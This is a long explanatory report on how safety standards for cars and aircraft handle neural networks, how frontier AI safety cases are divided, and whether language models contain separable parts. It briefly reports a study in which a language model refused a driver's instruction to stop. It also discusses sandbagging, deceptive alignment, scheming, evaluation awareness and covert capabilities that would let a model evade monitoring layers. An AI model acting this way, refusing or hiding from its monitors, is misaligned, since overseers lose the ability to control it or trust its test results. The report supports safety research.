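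Choosing a checker from another company removes some shared causes of error, such as common starting weights, but on this evidence it leaves much of the correlation. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A checker that uses a different method may help more, as Littlewood and Miller's model suggests, but only if it has trouble with different cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster type of judge and found that their errors were also correlated.

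None of these studies measured whether a checker misses the same dangerous actions that another model takes. Correlation on exam questions might be higher or lower than correlation on sabotage or harmful requests, so developers would have to measure joint failures on the hazard their safety case covers. This is feasible when models fail on several percent of cases, but much harder when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together less than once in a million demands, engineers need about three million demands without a joint failure, and a test that long measures the pair directly, so they no longer need to assume independence.

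## How do vehicle and aviation standards treat neural networks?

The standards described so far assume that engineers write down what an element must do and then build it to match. Developers of a neural network instead choose its structure, and training then sets its weights to fit a large collection of examples. They can require the network to find pedestrians in camera images, but they can't specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which may be why they need a network.

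*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the aerospace industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why two of the usual aviation methods don't work for neural networks. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but they can't trace requirements to a network's weights, because humans can't interpret them. Engineers also measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, because untested code may contain mistakes. This measure is useless for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

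Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that, without a full specification, confidence depends heavily on whether the tests were adequate. They also expect software changes every few months or weeks instead of every few years, so engineers would have to repeat those tests much more often.

### Hazards with nothing broken

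ISO 26262 deals poorly with hazards that arise without a hardware fault or programming error, because it is "fault-oriented" (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). For example, a camera network that has rarely seen anyone carrying a mattress might fail to recognise a person who crosses the road with one, even though the hardware works and the software runs as its programmers intended.

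ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in what engineers specified or in how well the system performs. According to Joyce and colleagues, ISO 26262 is about whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly, while ISO 21448 is about whether the function itself is safe enough.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions, such as low sun or an unusual load, that trigger an insufficiency. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe, and use testing and road experience to show that few unknown ones remain. The last step is the hardest to justify because engineers can't list scenarios they haven't thought of.

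The standard applies where safety depends on the system's awareness of its surroundings. It therefore leaves out some uses of AI, such as an engine controller that uses a neural network to improve performance.

### Allocating requirements to a network

UL Solutions notes that neither standard addresses the malfunctions and development process specific to machine learning. ISO tried to address these in 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

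ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both earlier standards to AI but has no equivalent of their detailed rules. According to the introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft, AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument. The document focuses on machine learning in general and excludes the details of particular methods, including deep neural networks.

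*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a neural network that estimates a battery's charge, shows how ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and its conventional elements, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the models inside it. Engineers analyse the hazards of the whole function first, then allocate safety requirements to the AI system.

They then have to make those requirements precise enough to test. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they do this using the range of inputs the system will face, the safety properties it needs, safety analyses, and insufficiencies that appear in use. For example, "detect pedestrians" might become a maximum miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres, in daylight and at night.

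*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. Engineers have not done this for Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and a person must take over on request. The tolerable miss rate for a neural network that processes camera images depends on what the other sensors miss, how the car reacts, and how often people step into the road.

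ISO/PAS 8800 does not appear to relax the rules for splitting a safety requirement. The draft's introduction lists the parts of ISO 26262 that it adapts as Parts 4, 6 and 8, which leaves out Part 9, where ASIL decomposition is defined. A neural network and a second element would therefore still have to meet both conditions for a split. The annexes give non-binding guidance on redundant architectures and on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks.

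### Aviation's ceiling at level C

Aviation authorities have been more explicit about assurance levels. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which tells applicants what evidence the agency expects. The paper calls the part of a system that contains machine learning an "AI/ML constituent". For now, EASA will accept a constituent only if none of its items needs development assurance level A or B. Engineers may give different levels to different constituents, but they may not reduce the level of any item inside one. EASA intends to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

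Under Beland's table, a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs one member at level A or two at level B. Two networks could not provide such a function on their own, however different they were. EASA's limits seem to allow a network at level C alongside an independent conventional item at level A.

A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE is writing a standard with a similar limit, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides about the draft, describes a first issue that covers only level C and below, and only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Engineers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment requires a higher level.

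The committee defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models, plus the data processing they need, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". Under this definition, a developer would gain little from finding separable parts inside one network.

The FAA has started with individual applications instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it partly because it needed only level D. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of its training data, and test results. The FAA approved a method for showing compliance, but it gave the network no reduction in assurance requirements for being one component of a larger system.

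The FAA is also concerned that the joint committee's draft concentrates on how developers produce a network. The agency wants evidence about the finished network, including its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

Most of the aviation documents are still drafts or proposals. EASA (2026) listed its own in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported the week of the conference that EASA had yet to respond to comments on its proposed rules, NPA 2025-07. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, will apply these general rules to particular areas of aviation.

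| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Full standard since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024; ISO lists a proposed Part 2 as abandoned in March 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposed in June 2026, adding reinforcement learning and advanced automation; EASA took comments until 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
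| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | First version, 2024; approvals proceed case by case |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Seventh draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026; EUROCAE lists supporting reports as drafts due by June 2027 |

### A simple checker beside a complex network

Engineers who want to use a neural network for something dangerous usually put a simple, strictly developed checker beside it. The checker compares each action the network proposes with a few rules. If the action breaks a rule, the checker blocks it and brings the system to a safe state. Favaro and Piovesan's safety element, for example, disabled the motor above a certain speed whatever the main processor commanded.

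*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the idea to AI in vehicles and presents it as a form of ASIL decomposition. Engineers turn the safety goals into formal specifications, and a monitor called FAME checks the AI component's behaviour against them as the car drives. If the component fails without reporting an error, the monitor must detect the failure and trigger the safe state. Engineers then don't have to show that the network is free of mistakes, but the safety case depends on the monitor catching enough of them.

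The checker needs a good safe state that it can reach in time, such as "motor off". Braking to a halt is usually safe on a quiet street, but in the fast lane of a motorway it can be as dangerous as driving on. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a checker that rejects the network's commands must hand control to another system that can fly the aircraft. If that backup is also a neural network, it too must be shown to be safe.

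The checker must also be able to recognise danger, which is easy when the rule concerns a speed or a temperature. In its concept paper, EASA also asks for monitoring that detects inputs outside the range a network was designed for. It considers this relatively simple for inputs such as tables of data, but much more complicated for images, video and language.

A checker meant to keep the car from hitting pedestrians has to know where they are, which is why the car needed a network in the first place. If the checker takes their positions from the same network, it will approve a path through the person with the mattress. A separate radar with simple software might detect that person, but it might also mistake a metal sign for an obstacle and brake hard in front of a lorry. The checker can cause this false braking by itself, so the network provides no redundancy against it.

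Language models are even harder to check. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into commands that control the car. They gave 30 requests to each of four models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and one model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers took less than 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, which is far too slow for steering.

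Feakins and colleagues wrote a safety argument for such a system in GSN, but had to leave the goal about a safety monitor incomplete because it was unclear how the monitor would work. A brake pedal that bypasses the model would let the driver stop the car when the model refuses to. But if the driver says "turn left after the van", a checker can confirm that the turn is gentle enough without establishing that it is the turn the driver meant. The carmaker can't easily correct the model either, because it usually buys the model from an AI company and has no say in the training. Feakins and colleagues show by experiment that these failures occur, but they make no claim about how often they would occur in everyday driving.

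### Shared weaknesses as dependent failures

Another option is to give the car two ways of perceiving the road and split the requirement between them. In *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sari and Reuss apply this decomposition to the whole processing chain, from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) through the perception algorithms to the algorithms that decide what the car does.

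They also propose several ways to extend dependent failure analysis to SOTIF shortcomings. An ordinary analysis would cover a power supply shared by a camera and a lidar, and an extended one should also cover thick fog, which can blind both sensors even when neither has a fault. Training data is another possible shared cause, because two networks trained on the same images may both fail to detect the person with the mattress.

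Extending the analysis this way is sensible, but the new causes are harder to find. Engineers can see a shared power supply on the wiring diagram, but they may not discover that two networks share a blind spot until both miss the same thing. EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. Language models from different companies would often fail that check. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the vehicle checks, while running, that its redundant subsystems are independent and diverse, then sets up suitable monitoring and voting.

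### Separate stages or one network

Many automated driving systems work in stages. Perception identifies objects, localisation works out where the car is, and planning chooses a path. Perception may pass planning a list of objects with their positions and speeds. With this interface, engineers can assign a requirement to perception alone and test it against labelled images. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) uses an object detector as its worked example. A detector suits the method well because engineers can compare each of its outputs with a correct answer.

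An end-to-end network takes in sensor data and outputs a path, or even steering and pedal commands. Training adjusts the whole network together. Its developers can require the car not to hit pedestrians, but there may be no point inside the network where "pedestrian detected" has a fixed meaning, in which case they can't allocate a detection requirement to any part of it. Retraining the network to correct one behaviour may change others, so developers can't assume that any earlier test results still hold.

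An advantage of end-to-end training is that the network might use details that an object list omits. For example, the list might record a pedestrian walking at one metre per second but not that she is looking at her phone. A planner that receives only the list can't take this into account.

Separate stages aren't independent in the ISO sense, because a failure in the first cascades into the second. If perception leaves a pedestrian off the list, the planner can't steer around them. Perception and planning therefore can't share the requirement to avoid pedestrians through ASIL decomposition. The interface is mainly useful for testing and for limiting the effects of a change, though a planner tuned to one perception network may perform worse with a more accurate replacement.

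Developers now combine the two designs. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains its driving model end to end but also has it produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads for validation and simulation. A separate layer in the car checks the planned path. Nvidia's January 2026 announcement of its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA describes an end-to-end network that drives and a conventional safety system that runs in parallel as a guardrail. Both are short public descriptions rather than safety cases. Before a safety argument could rely on either checker, an assessor would need to know which dangers it can detect without using the driving network's perception of the road.

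## How are safety cases for frontier AI divided today?

A carmaker knows what a neural network in its vehicle is for, whereas the developer of a frontier model sells one system that people will use to write software, summarise contracts, plan experiments and much else. Since 2024, researchers have proposed ways to write safety cases for frontier models. These proposals usually divide the case by type of argument, hazard or stage of development, and seldom by parts of the model.

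*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) set the pattern for frontier AI safety cases. Both justify using safety cases for AI partly by noting that other safety-critical industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods as well as the term "safety case".

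### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

A developer could argue that its model will not contribute to a major cyberattack because the model lacks the necessary skill. This is called an inability argument, and the developer could support it with tests of what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues published a template for this kind of argument in 2024. If the model does have the skill, the developer could argue that safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on access, would prevent the harm. Or it could argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it would not cause the harm even if it were able to and no safeguards stopped it.

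These arguments tend to depend on each other, although they look like redundant elements because any one of them would be enough if it were certain. A test measures a model's skill only if the model tries its best, so the inability argument depends on the claim that the model isn't deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. That claim is partly about trustworthiness. Similarly, an argument from monitoring depends on the claim that the model can't hide what it is doing, which is a claim about inability.

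Anthropic combines the types in this way in its "risk reports", which argue for a particular level of risk using claims, sub-claims and evidence, much as a safety case does. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes a claim about what to expect given earlier models and the training process, another about the alignment assessment, which looks for dangerous goals in the model, and another that the model is unable to undermine that assessment. Without this inability claim, good results in the assessment would be weak evidence that the model is trustworthy.

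### Hazards without a fixed function

For the parking brake, engineers started with its purpose, asked how it could go wrong, and paired each malfunction with a situation. Each of these steps is hard for a general-purpose model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover its capabilities afterwards. No complete specification exists, so engineers can't list the ways the model might depart from one.

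The operating environment is just as open-ended. A model's behaviour varies with its instructions, any further training and the software around it. To score exposure for an ASIL, engineers estimate how often a system will be in a dangerous situation. They can't do this for a model without knowing who will use it and for what. When a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, so that the evidence no longer describes the system in use.

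Developers therefore start with the harms they want to prevent and work backwards. AI researchers call the result a threat model, which Feakins and colleagues regard as similar to a hazardous event. Choosing which harms to include is partly a judgement. Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to catastrophes, which they define as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". But a badly specified goal could cause trivial harm in one setting and enormous harm in another. Feakins and colleagues ask whether it becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes the threshold, and who decides. Under ISO 26262, engineers would list both events and give them different severity scores.

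Severity is also difficult to score when humanity could die out or permanently lose control. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity then appears infinite, so even a negligible probability would make the risk unacceptable. They suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a developer to stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

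Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February has a separate argument for each threat model, and so does Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August. The August report covers the automation of research and development, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. The concern about misalignment is that a model working inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this could happen and then divides the argument by kind of misalignment:

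| Kind of misalignment | Claim about its likelihood or harm | Claim about mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Catastrophic harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |

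Three more claims apply to the whole argument: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed), the threat modelling is sufficient, and the risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient resembles the assumption in the parking brake diagram that an uncommanded release had only three causes. Anthropic treats sufficiency as a claim that needs support, so critics can examine the reasons for it. But even a careful search for pathways can't rule out others, and the search is harder for a system with no fixed function.

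Dividing a safety case by hazard is convenient, but hazards don't correspond to separate parts of a model. Training that reduces one hazard can increase another. For example, Feakins and colleagues describe using human ratings of a model's answers to train it not to help with weapons, and note that this may also make the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. A developer that measured sycophancy before this training has to measure it again afterward. A case with a module for each hazard would therefore also need interaction modules to cover how treating one hazard affects the others.

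### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI developers for basing safety arguments on tests of a finished model and neglecting the decisions that shaped it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Testing what happens when a bird hits an engine is only one of many steps.

An AI developer could likewise reduce a hazard by changing the training data, or by rejecting an architecture whose reasoning people cannot read. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to record such decisions, the reasons for them, and the risks that remain. They also want someone to be responsible for accepting those risks.

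Feakins and colleagues also criticise one published template for connecting the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly to evidence, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. AI developers also lack standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements. Feakins and colleagues suggest developing standards for each hazard, as the car industry has done with ASILs. This work could start from the capability levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to decide when stronger protections are needed.

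The case study applies these ideas to two hazardous events. In the first, a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The top goal of the GSN diagram is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this goal, the branch for each event divides into controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. Each of the resulting goals has its own evidence.

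For CBRN weapons, they explain how a developer might reduce the risk step by step. The hazard arises because the training data contains relevant information, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer trains the model on human ratings to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

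The evidence in the diagram comes from published research on various systems, so the case study shows how developers could organise such an argument but does not establish that any particular model is safe.

Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case by stage. Hilton and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had discussed separate components such as a "pretraining safety case", which would cover the first and largest phase of training. Feakins and colleagues argue that the stages affect one another too much for this, and that a safety case should evaluate the whole system. For example, the deployment team might plan to monitor the model by reading its reasoning, but an earlier architecture decision could make that reasoning unreadable.

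This is a good objection to writing the cases in isolation, but a weaker one to using stages as headings, which Feakins and colleagues do themselves under each hazard. A declared interface could record that the deployment module relies on readable reasoning, and the development module would then have to support the claim that the reasoning is readable. Separate cases are also practical because a developer must decide whether to start an expensive training run before there is a model to test.

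The researchers under criticism did not present their structures as finished. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment decisions but noted that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Researchers at the AI Security Institute then built on that framework's types of argument and described the results as "sketches" and "templates". Hilton and colleagues briefly discussed steps during development and listed open problems, including which notation to use and what the top-level claim should be.

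### Arguments built from templates

Lee and colleagues think AI developers need new building blocks for safety cases. They classify claims, arguments and evidence into types, and provide templates that authors can combine. They also describe four patterns for situations that conventional safety cases handle badly: when developers discover capabilities through testing, when there is no correct answer to test against, when the model keeps changing, and when a decision depends on whether a measurement crosses a threshold.

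Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody has a list of correct scores for these bids, so a safety argument might have to compare the system with the officials who previously did the job. Lee and colleagues warn that such comparisons often use a baseline that nobody formally certified. In those cases, showing that a system is no worse than its predecessor is weaker than showing that it is safe.

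Lee and colleagues want safety cases to update as new test results arrive, which partly answers the criticism that AI safety cases are written once, just before release. Feakins and colleagues also plan to work on reusable argument patterns. However, Lee and colleagues make only the argument composable. A template can remind an author to include a claim that two safeguards are independent, but the evidence for that claim has to come from the safeguards.

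### Are the layers of protection independent?

Developers often rely on several layers of protection because no single layer is reliable enough. For its internal use of models, Anthropic lists after-the-fact monitoring of the model's activity, security for the model's weights, sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block some actions.

To treat two such layers like the elements in an ASIL decomposition, engineers would have to show that each satisfies the safety requirement alone and that no shared cause can defeat both. Anthropic's argument about mitigation takes a different form. For most reversible threats from internal use, it is a chain of four steps:

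1. A misaligned model that causes serious harm will probably make several attempts.
2. If it does, many of these attempts will probably happen where Anthropic is monitoring.
3. If they do, Anthropic will probably detect at least one.
4. If it detects one, it will probably be able to limit the harm.

Each step assumes that the previous one has happened, so the argument does not require the steps to be independent. But the evidence for each step must come from cases in which the previous one has happened. For example, a monitor's average detection rate may be much higher than its rate for a model that has already passed the alignment assessment.

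The third step also depends on whether the chances of catching different attempts are independent. Suppose a monitor has a 30% chance of detecting each attempt. If the chances are independent, it will catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. But if it always detects 30% of the kinds of harmful action and never detects the rest, and the model makes ten attempts of the same kind, the chance of catching any of them is still only 30%.

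A more serious shared cause is covert capability, meaning a model's ability to hide what it is doing. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely partly because it has seen none in earlier models, but this is good evidence only if those models could not have hidden it. Monitoring also works much less well against a model with covert capabilities. If Anthropic underestimates these capabilities, it may underestimate both the chance that a model is misaligned and the chance that monitoring will fail.

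Covert capabilities would then act like the shared failures that a beta factor measures. If they caused half of each layer's misses, two layers that each miss 10% of dangerous models would together miss about 5%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is another shared cause. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could produce misleading results in the alignment assessment, capability tests and monitoring trials. Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that evaluation awareness and covert capabilities may be greater than it believes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about risk, reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

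Training methods can share causes of failure too. In the CBRN example, the developer trains the model with human ratings and then deliberative alignment, but both change the same weights. If the developer is wrong about which answers are dangerous, it may build the same mistake into both. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This large improvement is not evidence that another training method would catch the remaining cases.

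The case for independence is stronger for sandboxes and weight security, because they operate outside the model and do not rely on its being aligned. They resemble partitioning in this respect. However, a model that is good enough at finding security flaws might defeat both, so the argument for them still depends partly on the model's inability to do so. If the monitor is another language model, its errors may be correlated with those of the model it monitors, as language models' errors are on question-answering tests.

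The August report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Any faults Claude finds may be useful, but its approval is poor evidence that it is safe, because a misaligned model might also approve.

### How METR judged Anthropic's argument

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

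The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but they based this mainly on inability, meaning the models' limited capabilities. They found the case for safeguards and for trustworthiness through alignment training much less convincing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Relying on inability is a problem for future reports, because evidence of inability weakens as models improve. The August report covers only the models that Anthropic had by 15 July 2026.

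Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The GSN standard allows whoever writes a module to keep some evidence private. In this case, readers with only the public evidence would have been too confident in one of the main safeguards.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about automated research and development. In its review of the February report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to internal data for its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk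 from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the evidence for that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish METR's highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might have reached a different conclusion.

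In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims provide some structure, but some only call an outcome "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to think of a test result that would disprove such a claim.

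## What separable parts are found inside trained language models?

Most current safety cases for frontier AI treat the model as a single piece. To argue for its safety part by part, a developer would first need to identify separable parts. Engineers don't decide which of an ordinary language model's weights will handle French and which will handle chemistry, so researchers have to find any separable parts after training.

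### The stream that all layers share

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which process the tokens in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, explain how the layers communicate. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately and contains the layer's neurons. Each component takes the current stream as its input and adds its output to the stream. After layer ℓ, the stream is therefore:

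*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *h*<sub>0</sub> + the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs in layers 1 to ℓ

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> represents the token itself. Because the outputs add up, researchers can calculate each component's direct contribution. But each component can also influence every later one, and many of them write to the same numbers, without anything like the memory protection that separates programs on a shared aircraft computer.

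A single neuron is rarely a useful part, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than its stream has numbers by using a different pattern across many numbers for each concept, with the patterns overlapping. Researchers call such a pattern a feature if it predicts when a concept is present and changing it changes the related behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons.

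### Why reading information out is not enough

Suppose researchers suspect that a group of neurons is a model's chemistry part. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the neurons' activity whether a text is about chemistry. If the probe succeeds, that information is decodable from the group. To show that the group is also a separable part, they have to show that switching it off makes the model worse at chemistry but no worse at anything else.

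A successful probe guarantees neither result. The model may not use the chemistry information that the probe finds, or the neurons that carry it may also be essential for history. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that probes identify correlations without establishing that the model uses the information.

High activity can mislead researchers in the same way. Le and Li reported in 2026 that switching off neurons that earlier researchers had selected for being active in one language had almost no language-specific effect.

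### Subjects and languages in three models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, ran both kinds of test on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a total of 939,008 MLP neurons. They looked first for parts that handle four academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), then for parts that handle English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

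For each neuron, they measured its average activity on each of the four kinds of text and divided each average by the sum of all four. A neuron with no preference has a 25% share for each kind. They counted a neuron as strongly selective if one kind of text accounted for more than 60% of its activity.

No neuron in any of the models was strongly selective for a subject. For 99% of neurons, the largest share was below 39%. Yet a probe could identify the subject from the models' activations with more than 85% accuracy. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the threshold.

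Armstrong and colleagues then tested removal. For each kind of text, they took the 2% of neurons with the highest share, set their activity to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at each of the four kinds. They subtracted the damage from switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. (They exempted the 0.1% of neurons that are most active overall, because a model needs those for everything.)

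The results form a damage matrix, a grid with a row for each group of neurons switched off and a column for each kind of text tested. The diagonal shows the damage to the intended target, and the other cells show side effects. If the parts are separable, the diagonal numbers are large and the rest are close to zero. If switching off the "Spanish" neurons harms English and code as much as Spanish, the numbers along that row are similar.

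For languages and code, almost all the damage was on the diagonal:

| Model | Strongly selective neurons | Average damage to the target | Average damage to the other three | Drop in mathematics score with code neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 | 17.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 | 24.0 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 | 16.0 points |

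The damage is measured in nats, a unit of prediction error. Each additional nat divides the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 2.7, on average. The largest effect was in Mistral-7B, where switching off the Chinese neurons added 8.58 nats of error on Chinese text, cutting that probability more than 5,000-fold. It added only 0.013 nats on English text, which cut the probability by about 1%. A negative number means that the neurons mattered less for the other texts than randomly chosen neurons did.

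The subject matrices had no such pattern. The average damage to the target subject was at most 2.4 times the average damage to the others, and switching off the "elementary science" neurons harmed performance in all four subjects.

The neuron groups for any two subjects overlapped by at most 1.6%, and those for any two languages by under 0.3%. A researcher can therefore make separate lists of neurons for two subjects without having found two separable parts.

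### The mathematics that depended on code

The last column of the table shows that switching off the code neurons also reduced mathematical ability, a side effect that does not appear in the damage matrix. Armstrong and colleagues gave the models 150 school mathematics problems written in English. Llama-3.2-3B solved 29.3% of them with random neurons switched off, but only 5.3% with the code neurons off. The other two models also lost much of their mathematical ability.

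The matrix could not show this because it had no column for mathematics. A nearly perfect diagonal shows only that the other tested abilities survived, and a general-purpose model has far more abilities than the four tested.

With only 150 problems, small differences mean little. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored five points higher with random neurons switched off than with none. The drop for code is more convincing because it is large in all three models. Switching off the English neurons lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 13 points but hardly changed the scores of the other two.

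Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separable parts form where different parts of the training data use different tokens. Chinese and English texts share few tokens, so training on one mostly doesn't change the weights used for the other, but questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them adjusts many of the same weights. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment compared finished models and did not vary their training data.

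All three models are small by current standards. The four subjects are also broad, and a narrower subject might have its own part. Selecting neurons by their activity may miss parts that another method would find. The damage to the target increased with model size, but each size came from a different model family, so size may not be the cause. If the results hold for larger models, they are discouraging for a developer who wants to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens, because that knowledge is more like a subject than a language.

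A study of attention heads gives some further evidence that languages are easier to separate. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) selected the five of Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads whose output was most similar to the model's feature for French, and reversed the sign of what those heads add to the residual stream. On 3,188 questions in French, the proportion of answers in French fell from 85% to under 2%, and the model switched to English. They measured only the language of the answers, not whether the answers were still correct.

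Su and colleagues also reversed five heads associated with San Francisco. When they then asked the model for five cities in California, its answer included New York, London and Chicago, so the change had evidently damaged more than its knowledge of San Francisco.

### Searching for parts without labels

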